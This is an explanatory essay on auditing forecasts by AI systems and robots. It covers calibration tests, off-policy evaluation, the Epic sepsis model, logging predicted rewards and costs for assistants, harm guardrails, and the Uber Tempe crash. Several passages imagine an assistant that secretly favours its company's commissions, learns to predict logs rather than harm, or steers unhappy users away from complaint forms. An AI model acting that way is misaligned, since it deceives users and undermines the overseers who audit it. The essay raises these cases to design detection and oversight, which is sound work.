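Log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and they differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the robot gives a 97% chance of a clear aisle and someone steps out, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.94 and the log score is 3.5. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, but the log score almost doubles to 6.9. At 100%, the log score is infinite. The log score's heavier penalty suits a safety investigation, but a single wrong forecast made at 100% could outweigh thousands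 of good ones, so developers often cap forecasts just short of certainty.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p equals q. The expected absolute difference between p and y is instead q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, a straight line in p, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would get the best score by saying 100%.

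*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the forecasts of 97%, the event should happen about 97% of the time. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, sorts forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |average forecast in group g − observed frequency in group g|

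A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling cases apart. Suppose people block 10 of 100 aisles. Robot A gives every aisle a 10% chance of being blocked. Robot B gives 20 aisles a 50% chance, and 10 of those are blocked. It gives the other 80 a 0% chance, and none are blocked. Both robots have a calibration error of zero, but only B's predictions help it decide where to slow down. B also has the better Brier score, 0.05 compared with 0.09 for A, where lower is better.

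Calibration also depends on which forecasts the analyst includes. Hu and colleagues found that one set of risk estimates had a calibration error of 0.027 over all possible actions but 0.039 over the actions the controller selected, because choosing the action that looks best favours actions whose estimates are too optimistic.

### One failure and nine failures

Suppose a robot gives each of 100 actions a 2% chance of failure. If the forecasts are right and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Seeing one failure is therefore unsurprising, and is very little evidence for or against the forecasts.

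Now suppose nine actions fail. The chance of nine or more failures is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k actions fail. The sum is about 0.00019, or 2 in 10,000. Either something very unlikely happened or the 2% was too low.

The Brier score alone would not have revealed the problem. These forecasts score 0.087, which looks close to perfect because most actions succeeded. Forecasting a 9% chance of failure for every action would have scored slightly better, at 0.082.

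A result this extreme can also occur when the forecasts are accurate. If one wet patch of floor caused all nine failures, the failures were not independent, and the result is closer to a single piece of bad luck. An analyst who checks 5,000 batches of 100 actions should expect about one batch like this even if every forecast is right.

The same problem affects anyone who repeats the calculation after every action, because a perfect forecaster will eventually have an unlucky run. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests that allow continuous checking. A simple test on the same principle starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each outcome. To compare the stated 2% with a suspected 8%, the analyst multiplies by

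- 0.08/0.02 = 4 after a failure
- 0.92/0.98 ≈ 0.939 after a success.

If the 2% is right, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.939 = 1, so the value does not grow on average. A theorem called *Ville's inequality* then implies that the value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the analyst looks. With nine failures in 100 actions, the value ends at about 835. If the failures came at every eleventh action, it would pass 100 at action 77, and the analyst could stop the robot then. With two failures in 100 actions, it would fall to about 0.03.

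A rising value marks a period of poor calibration, according to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), while a falling one may mean either that the forecasts are good or that they have become wrong in a new way. Falling values can also make drift slow to detect. After 1,000 good forecasts, the value will be so close to zero that it could take dozens of failures to bring it back to 100. To avoid this, the analyst can start a new test every week. Each week then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, which averages out to no more than about one every two years.

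The robot's four-second forecasts need a further correction because they overlap, and one person stepping out can make all forty pending forecasts wrong. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) states that simple multiplication is not valid when outcomes arrive several steps late. One solution is to split the forecasts into forty series so that no two forecasts in the same series overlap, run a test on each series and average the forty resulting values. For forecasts made k steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* gives an alarm threshold of 2.718 × ln(k)/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For forty steps and a 1% chance, the threshold rises from 100 to about 1,000.

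### The outcomes of actions not taken

The log contains only the outcome of the chosen action, so it can't directly show whether another action would have been better. If the robot slows down and nothing happens, we can't observe what would have happened at full speed. Comparing the cases in which the robot slowed with those in which it didn't won't tell us either, because the robot slows in the more dangerous aisles.

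An analyst can get around this if the software chooses partly at random and logs the probability of its choice. Suppose the software picks action B with probability p, and B's average result is r. The analyst wants to know how "always B" would have done. She divides the result of each B record by p, counts every other record as zero, and averages over all the records. Since B makes up a share p of the records, the expected average is

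p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r.

The probability cancels, leaving the average result of B. The same reasoning works if the probabilities vary from one decision to the next, or if the new rule chooses different actions in different situations. For a rule π that would choose π(x) in situation x, the estimate from N decisions is

V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] × rᵢ/pᵢ

where aᵢ is the action taken, rᵢ its result, pᵢ its logged probability, and the bracket equals 1 if the rule agrees with the action taken and 0 otherwise. This is *inverse propensity scoring*. Agarwal and colleagues use it to evaluate many possible rules on one log without running any of them.

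Suppose an assistant made ten decisions. It took A eight times, with a logged probability of 0.8, and succeeded four times. It took B twice, with a logged probability of 0.2, and succeeded both times. The estimates are

- always A: (1/10) × 4/0.8 = 0.5
- always B: (1/10) × 2/0.2 = 1.0.

Switching to B on this evidence would be a mistake. Each B record counts five times, so if one of the two had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.5, the same as for A. An action that works only 23% of the time would still succeed in both of two tries about 5% of the time. If the assistant had chosen B three times and succeeded each time, the formula would have given an impossible success rate of 1.5.

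If B's true success rate is 0.5, the estimate from ten such decisions has a standard deviation of 0.47. A thousand decisions would reduce it to 0.047. To reach the same precision, an action with a logged probability of 1% needs roughly 20 times as many decisions as one with 20%.

The method fails for an action whose probability was zero. MSN could choose at random in a third of cases because a poorly chosen news story does little harm, but letting a robot speed into occupied aisles at random would be too dangerous. A planner that always takes its top-ranked option has a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, so its logs can't be used for this kind of estimate. The same is true of two of the controllers in Hu and colleagues' simulation. Developers can still randomise between options that are all safe, such as two routes to the same shelf, and use simulation for the others.

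Long tasks are difficult too. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each with probability 0.5, the probability of that exact sequence is 1 in 1,024, so hardly any logged run will match a new rule at every step.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a robot sounds its horn whenever it predicts a 30% chance that a worker will step out in front of it, and most workers stay where they are because they hear the horn. Over 100 such cases, perhaps only two workers step out. The forecasts would look fifteen times too high even if 30 workers would have stepped out without the horn.

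*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the same difficulty in schools that predict which students will fail to graduate. If the school helps those students and they graduate, correct predictions appear wrong. The paper therefore treats the chance of an outcome as depending on both the person and the decision. For the robot, this means storing two forecasts, such as "30% if silent, 2% if the horn sounds", and recording whether the horn sounded. The analyst can then check the second forecast against the 100 cases, while the first remains untested.

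Testing the first would require some cases in which the robot stays silent. Kim and Perdomo's learning method also assumes data from randomly assigned decisions. The robot could slow to a harmless speed and then sound its horn in a random half of cases, although slowing down may itself change what the worker does.

If developers score a system only on accuracy, it may also learn to make the world easier to predict. Kim and Perdomo note that when a prediction influences the outcome, minimising squared error doesn't account for whether that outcome is good. A school that predicted a struggling student would fail, and so gave up on them, might cause the failure and get a better Brier score as a result.

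### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis has had most of these problems. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells hospital records software, released the tool in 2018. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the Epic Sepsis Model against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The usual measure for such models is the *AUC*, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's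 *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

Part of the gap came from the choice of outcome record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also removed scores made after a clinician had intervened. Scoring a patient as high-risk after treatment has started may raise a model's AUC without helping anyone.

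Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits.

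These results depend on how the researchers matched scores with outcomes. When they counted each visit once and set the alarm level at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. They also treated every 15-minute score as a separate forecast of whether sepsis would begin within four hours. By that measure, only 2% to 4% of the alarms were right, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alarms to find one case. The first measure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to a nurse's experience of repeated alarms.

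The score that triggered an alarm ranged from 14 at one hospital to 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a logged score of 30 is hard to interpret without the name of the hospital.

The researchers' comparison excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model isn't reliable in that period without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The researchers' definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as healthy, and a low score for that patient would count as a correct prediction.

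The alarms may also have influenced the outcomes. A doctor who sees an alarm may order the culture and antibiotics that help a patient meet the definition, which makes the model look more accurate. But if early treatment prevents organ failure, a correct alarm looks false. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

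The new version was triggering the alarms while the old one ran silently, so any tendency for alarms to produce matching diagnoses would have favoured the new version. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarms to care for patients. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests that any overall effect was small, but the alarms could still have changed which patients were diagnosed. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

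## Recording predicted rewards and costs in AI assistants

An AI assistant that books hotels has to judge which room would suit the user, and the company that runs the assistant may earn more from some rooms than others. If the log contains only the booking, nobody can tell whether the assistant misjudged the user's taste or favoured the company.

Under this proposal, the assistant writes an entry before each consequential action, such as spending money, sending a message or deleting a file. The entry contains two estimates for every option the assistant considered, including those it rejected. The *predicted reward* is how good the assistant expects the result to be by a stated measure, and the *predicted cost* is the harm or expense it expects. For each estimate, the assistant also records who would benefit or bear the harm or expense, which may be the user, the company or a third party,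 such as a colleague whose meeting the assistant moves. An outcome record with the actual figures is added later.

### Three hotels

Suppose a user asks for the best hotel under $300 for a two-night trip. The assistant finds three hotels, one of which pays the company a commission. It estimates what each stay is worth to her, meaning the most she would pay if she knew what it would be like.

| Hotel | Worth to user | Cost to user | Commission to company | User's net gain | Net gain plus commission |
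|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | $420 | $290 | $0 | $130 | $130 |
| Park | $400 | $295 | $40 | $105 | $145 |
| Grand | $520 | $380 | $0 | $140 | $140 |

An assistant that adds up everyone's gains will book the Park. One that counts only the user's net gain will book the Grand. One that looks for the most valuable stay within her limit, as she asked, will book the Station.

If the log kept only the total score, the entry would read "Park, 145", and the Park would look like the best choice. The separate figures show that the Park leaves the user $25 worse off than the Station and scores higher only because of the commission.

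After the stay, her card statement shows a charge of $313, which includes an $18 city tax that the assistant overlooked. The company's accounts confirm the $40 commission. The value of the stay to her is much harder to check. If asked, she may say she would have paid about $380, or she may not answer. An assistant that learns from these records will therefore get better feedback about the company's gain than about hers.

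### Why the log needs two numbers

The user's request sets a limit. In general, if R is the reward of action a, C is its cost and b is the limit, the assistant should

maximise E[R(a)] subject to E[C(a)] ≤ b,

where E means the expected value. Many systems instead maximise a single weighted score,

E[R(a)] − λE[C(a)],

where λ sets how many dollars of reward it takes to justify a dollar of cost.

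If a developer set λ to 1.12, the Station's weighted score would be 95.2 and the Grand's 94.4, so the assistant would choose the Station. But if the Grand were worth $530 instead of $520, its score would rise to 104.4, and the assistant would book it even though it is $80 over the limit. No fixed weight works as a limit, because a large enough reward can always outweigh the cost.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example of why a single score can be insufficient. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a system that considers only recovery has no reason to prefer either. But treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40% and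 kills 10% who would have lived without it. The net benefit is 30% in both cases, so a log that recorded only net benefit would omit the harm from treatment 2.

*Counterfactual harm* proposes giving harm extra weight in the score. The score is still a weighted sum, but to calculate it the system has to estimate harm separately, and against a baseline. Booking the Park leaves the user $25 worse off if she would otherwise have booked the Station herself, but $105 better off if she would otherwise have stayed at home. A cost entry should therefore include the alternative used as the baseline.

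*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) used a simulation to compare a penalty on AI agents' computing costs with a hard limit. A penalty tuned to match the budget on average led to overspending in 91.5% of runs. Software that enforced the hard limit by checking each action's forecast cost against the remaining budget never overspent and used 99.9% of the budget. The penalty ignored how much money was left. One that took this into account might have done better, but it would have needed a separate record of costs.

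Hard limits can be too rigid. The user might gladly pay $301 for a hotel worth $600 to her. Because the log includes rejected options, the assistant can show her that hotel and ask whether she wants to raise the limit.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of this proposal come from different works. The concern about divided interests is central to *AI loyalty*, in which Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an assistant loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user first. They expected assistants to book travel one day, and describe a system that makes a worse choice for its user because its creator receives a kickback.

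They want companies to remove clear conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. They also want users or auditors to be able to see the system's goal function, the formula that defines what it tries to achieve. They don't ask the assistant to log a predicted reward or cost. An auditor could see from the goal function that commissions count towards the score, but would need the figures for the booking to see that the commission had decided it.

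Aguirre and colleagues doubt that notices to users are enough, because companies either bury them in the terms of use or show so many that people ignore them. A log avoids this problem if an auditor reads it for users. A simpler solution is to remove the temptation by charging a subscription, so that the company's income depends on whether people use the assistant and not on which hotel it books.

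*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public description of what a reinforcement learning system optimises, called a *Reward Report*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A Reward Report lists the measures the designers considered, explains why they chose the ones they did and sets the conditions for updating the document. The white paper recommends that regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups use these reports for outside oversight.

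Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed the format further in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and a March 2023 version includes a worked example for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. They point out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the software minimises travel time or fuel.

An investigator needs both the prediction record for a single action and the Reward Report that describes the whole system. A predicted reward of 0.8 means little without a definition of the reward. If a video app switches in March from rewarding viewing time to rewarding user ratings, a 0.8 from February and a 0.8 from April measure different things. Each log entry should therefore include the version number of the Reward Report in effect at the time.

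### Estimating harm before each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail*, software that estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if it is too high. A developer could store the same estimate as a predicted cost.

The difficulty is that several theories about the world may fit the data while disagreeing about the danger. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% given the data so far, and they put the chance of harm from an action at 1%, 10% and 90%. The average, weighted by probability, is

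0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 7.7%.

A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action, although it is very dangerous if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. One of their rules multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.045, so the guardrail uses the third theory's estimate of 90% and blocks the action. They prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, as long as the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

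An assistant's data are different because its own choices affect what it sees next, so the paper has another rule for this case. The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is 0.1, it drops the third theory, because its 5% probability is less than a tenth of the combined 100%, and the estimate of harm is 10%. If α is 0.04, it keeps the third theory and the estimate is 90%.

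The researchers tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, which the agent had to infer from its winnings. The machine exploded if a single payout was too large, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail.

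With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the simple average. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is high enough throughout a game, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of settings, all equally likely at the start. The paper lists limiting this excess caution as an unsolved problem.

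The experiment also shows why a log should add up predicted risks over a whole session. Even a guardrail given the true chance of an explosion for every lever allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, even though every entry in the log is within the limit.

### What an assistant could log today

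A deployed assistant may not calculate a predicted reward. Developers commonly train a *reward model* on people's ratings of answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After training, the assistant can work without the reward model. A developer who wants to log a predicted reward has four main ways to get one.

| Method | What it estimates | Whether it separates the user from the company | Whether it affects the choice |
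|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorer | How highly people would rate the action | Only with a scorer for each | Only if the software ranks options by score |
| Value estimate | Total future reward, as defined in training | Only with an estimate for each | Yes, if the system plans with it |
| Stated forecast | Whatever the developer asks for | Yes | Uncertain without a test |
| External world model | The action's effects, which another program can score | Yes, if the scoring program does | Yes, if it can block or rank actions |

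The developer can keep running the reward model as a separate scorer after training. But a score of 2.3 has no natural unit, and the people whose ratings trained the model may have judged how good an answer looked without seeing what happened next. They might rate a confident hotel recommendation highly even if the hotel turns out to be noisy.

A *value estimate* is closer to a real prediction. Some reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate the sum of all future rewards from the current situation, usually with less weight on later ones. If each step of delay reduces the weight by 10%, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 to the estimate. The network learns to predict the reward that the developer used in training, so if that reward combines user satisfaction and company revenue, the estimate will too.

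A language model can generate a forecast in dollars for each person, which is the format required for the log. However, these forecasts are often too optimistic and may not have influenced the model's choice.

An external world model is a separate program that predicts what an action would lead to. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one for language-model agents in *DreamGuard*. It keeps a compact summary of the agent's past steps and predicts how a proposed action would change that summary. It uses this prediction to estimate the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the agent is gradually heading towards harm. For example, an agent might leak an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link to it, even though each step looks routine on its own.

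In the researchers' tests, DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per call and intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the long unsafe runs. It estimates risk but not benefit, so it provides only half of the proposed entry. The decision log in its published algorithm records only the step number and the decision to pass, hold or block the action. Lin and colleagues could add the risk scores with a small change, which would let an investigator distinguish actions that barely passed from those that passed easily.

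A model is needed only to estimate how much each of the three hotels is worth to the user. The booking system already has the room prices, and the company's contracts specify the commissions, so the commissions are among the easiest numbers to log even though they are the most sensitive.

The list of rejected options is more likely to be incomplete. If the search tool removes hotels that pay no commission before the language model sees the results, the assistant may accurately record that it chose the best of three partner hotels. Aguirre and colleagues mention assistants that allow purchases only from a particular vendor. The log has to include the options the search tool found and the rule it used to remove some of them to reveal this filtering.

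### Checking forecasts of computing costs

Providers measure computing cost exactly and usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text. Besanson's software forecasts the number of tokens in a model's reply from the length of the prompt, using past calls of the same kind to the same model. It adds a safety margin and allows the call only if the total fits the remaining budget. Afterwards, it logs the forecast next to the actual cost and updates the forecasting formula. In a simulation, the typical error fell from about 4,000 tokens to the level of random noise within about 20 calls.

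Besanson tested the safety margin on 42,028 replies from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A margin calculated by assuming that errors follow a bell curve should have covered the actual cost 95% of the time. It did so only 92% of the time, because large overruns were more common than a bell curve would produce.

*Split conformal prediction* avoids that assumption by taking the margin from past errors. With 999 past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the software uses the 950th as its margin. If the next call resembles the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in that order, so it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time. On the ChatGPT data, coverage stayed within half a percentage point of the target. But a margin set on short conversations to cover 90% of costs covered 98.8% in long ones, which would make the software refuse calls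 it could afford. Adjusting the margin after each result brought coverage back to 90%.

*Green SARC* does not log how useful the agent's work was, and one of its tests shows why a log of costs should also record rewards. Besanson used 3,000 recorded runs of a coding agent, 49.3% of which had solved their task, to calculate the effect of cutting long prompts. Capping prompts at half the typical length would save 55.7% of the tokens but remove text from every run. Capping them at twice the typical length would save only 2.3%, so the tighter cap would look better in a log that recorded only costs. In the worst case, in which every successful run that lost text would have failed, the tighter cap would reduce the success rate to zero and the looser one would reduce it to 42.3%. The true effect is unknown because nobody ran the agent again with the shorter prompts.

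### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will usually be too high. Suppose two hotels are equally good, and the assistant's estimate for each is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. The assistant picks the hotel with the higher estimate. In three of the four possible combinations, at least one estimate is $20 too high, so the assistant picks a hotel it has overestimated. In the fourth, both estimates are $20 too low. The average error for the chosen hotel is

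(20 + 20 + 20 − 20)/4 = $10 too high.

The same is true in general. Let μᵢ be the true reward of option i, and let Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ be its estimate, where the error εᵢ is zero on average. The assistant chooses the option k with the highest estimate. The highest estimate is always at least as large as the estimate for any particular option, so its average is at least as large as the best true reward. The chosen option's true reward can't be more than the best, so

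E[X_k] = E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ_k].

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimiser's curse*. It is largest when the options are about equally good and their errors are independent. For n equally good options with normally distributed errors, the average overestimate, in standard deviations, is

∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is below x. This gives 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If the errors have a standard deviation of $20, an assistant that chooses among ten equally good hotels will overestimate its choice by about $31 on average.

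An auditor should expect outcomes to fall somewhat short of predictions even when the assistant is honest. The estimates for rejected options also help the auditor judge how large a shortfall to expect, because they show how many options there were and how close they seemed.

Costs have the opposite bias. A hotel that will cost $305 can pass a $300 limit only if the assistant underestimates its cost. The bookings that pass will therefore tend to cost more than predicted, even if the estimates for all the hotels were right on average.

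The assistant can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average. If the true worth of hotels varies around an average m with variance s², and the estimation errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (X − m) × s²/(s² + σ²).

Suppose the average hotel is worth $400 to the user, and both standard deviations are $20. An estimate of $440 then becomes $420. If the distributions are normal and the values of m, s and σ are right, $420 is the average true worth of hotels estimated at $440, so choosing the hotel with the highest corrected estimate no longer creates a bias. If all the hotels are equally good, s is zero and every estimate becomes $400.

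*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly high predictions can turn out. The researchers wanted to choose good examples for training a robot arm. For each of 384 starting positions in a simulator, they had one existing sequence of movements and four alternatives. One model generated a video of what each sequence would look like, and another scored the video for progress, safety and other qualities. The researchers also ran every sequence in the simulator to get its actual score.

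The sequence with the highest predicted score replaced the existing one in 310 cases and did worse in 219 of them (71%). The average actual score still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the gains in the other 91 cases outweighed the losses. Only 23 of the 310 replacements met the paper's definition of a serious overestimate, which required a predicted score of at least 0.58, an actual score of at most 0.42 and a gap of at least 0.20. The optimiser's curse probably contributed to the poor choices, but the scoring model was also weak. When it compared two sequences from the same starting position, it ranked them correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

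The researchers then trained an "auditor" model to recognise predictions that were likely to be serious overestimates. They accepted a replacement only if the auditor rated its risk low enough and its predicted advantage was large enough. This left 111 replacements, of which 53% did worse than the original. The average score stayed at 0.460, because the checks had removed good replacements as well as bad ones. Robots trained on the resulting selection still succeeded in more simulated tasks (76.3%) than those trained on sequences selected by predicted score alone (74.2%) or on the existing sequences (73.3%).

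An assistant's log couldn't provide the same training data for an auditor. Kong and colleagues could run all five sequences from the same starting point, but a guest stays in only one of the three hotels, so the log would have no outcomes for the other two.

They also tested the method on recordings of a physical robot arm. Of the 60 runs selected by predicted score, 45 completed the task, but only 35 did so without problems such as a collision. In one example, two runs pushed a block to its goal, but one hit an obstacle on the way. A record of task completion alone would be identical for both runs, so outcome records need a separate field for harm.

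### Objections and replies

One objection is that the logged reward may not measure what is good for the user. An assistant could perfectly predict how long people will watch a video that they later regret watching. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that a user's best interest is hard to define, and that one person's interests can conflict with each other. They distinguish these cases from a clear conflict of interest, such as a kickback.

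The log is more useful for detecting kickbacks, because an auditor can look for them without a perfect measure of the user's good. Suppose the company hides its bias by adding $30 to the estimated worth of every partner hotel. The Park would then be worth $430 on paper, and the assistant could appear to choose it for the user's sake. But guests' later reports would fall short of the predictions by about $30 more for partner hotels than for others. If the error for a single stay has a standard deviation of $100, then with 200 reports for each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of

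100 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = $10.

A $30 gap would be three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. The auditor should compare similar hotels and similar numbers of options, because the optimiser's curse could otherwise produce a gap. This test works even if the guests' reports are crude, as long as they are equally crude for both groups.

Another objection is that a system trained on its own log may learn to make cautious forecasts instead of accurate ones. Suppose the developer penalises each dollar of cost overrun nine times as heavily as each dollar of overestimate. The system then learns to pad its forecasts until the actual cost exceeds them only 10% of the time. The developer can avoid this by scoring forecasts with squared error, for which the best forecast is the average cost, and adding any safety margin separately.

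The system may learn to predict what the log will show instead of what will happen, a problem Bengio and colleagues discuss in the guardrail paper. As long as the recording process works, "harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" always match, so the data can't be used to tell which of them the system has learned to predict. If the recording ever fails, the data will fit predictions of the log better than predictions of harm. An assistant that learned to avoid recorded complaints might steer unhappy guests away from the feedback form. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail tries to prevent the first instance.

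A later paper from the same group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, goes further and proposes a predictor whose training never uses the results of its own deployed outputs, either to update it or to select its successors. The paper gives theoretical arguments that such a predictor would have no stake in what happens. However, the predictor couldn't learn from its mistakes as Besanson's cost forecaster does. That learning is incomplete too, because if the forecaster greatly overestimates the cost of some type of call, the software will refuse every such call and there will be no actual cost to correct the estimate.

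The last objection is that measuring outcomes means watching users. To find out whether the hotel was worth $420, a company might want to read the guest's messages, track her location or study how she sounds when she talks about the trip. Aguirre and colleagues criticise companies for collecting more and more personal data whether or not the user benefits, and companies could use an outcome log as another excuse to do so.

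Most of this data isn't necessary. The card statement shows the cost, and one question after the trip gives a rough idea of the reward. The company can also ask a random sample of guests instead of everyone. If 400 sampled guests answer whether they would book the same hotel again, the share who say yes will be within about five percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. People who agree to answer may differ from those who don't, but secretly monitoring the rest would be a poor solution.

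Predictions can also contain private information. An assistant that compares clinics for a user might store a guess about her illness and an estimate of the most she would pay for treatment. The company could use that estimate to raise the price. She could keep the detailed entries on her own device and send the company only the average errors for each type of booking. An auditor could still compare the errors for partner hotels with those for other hotels, but would need her permission to examine any individual choice.

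## Reconstructing accidents of vehicles and robots

After a collision, an investigator can use prediction records to find the moment when the software's picture of the scene first went wrong. The work has six steps:

1. Copy the data before the vehicle overwrites them, and note the software version and the map it was using.
2. Put all the recordings on one clock.
3. Rebuild the scene as the software perceived it, including where it placed each object and how it classified it.
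4. Draw each predicted path next to the path that the person or vehicle actually took.
5. Find the first point at which the two paths differ by more than the sensors' margin of error.
6. Change one thing, such as the forecast or the braking rule, and rerun the software in simulation to see whether the accident still happens.

Investigators have to align the clocks of different recordings because a car at 44 mph travels about two metres in a tenth of a second. They usually choose an event that appears in every recording, such as the first contact, and call it time zero. With one shared event they can correct a clock that was set wrong, but they need two to detect a clock that runs fast or slow.

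Where possible, the actual path in step 4 should come from video, marks on the road or a separate instrument rather than from the software that made the forecast. The first difference between the predicted and actual paths is only a starting point, because software sometimes corrects an early error in time and a later error causes the accident.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but according to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

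Uber played back the recorded data for the investigators, who found that the car's radar had detected the woman with the bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. After that, most detections came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the dashboard video, she becomes visible about two seconds before impact, so the video alone might suggest that the car had little time to react.

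| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the next lane | No |
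| 1.5 | Other | Stays still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. It gave no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as an object that had just appeared.

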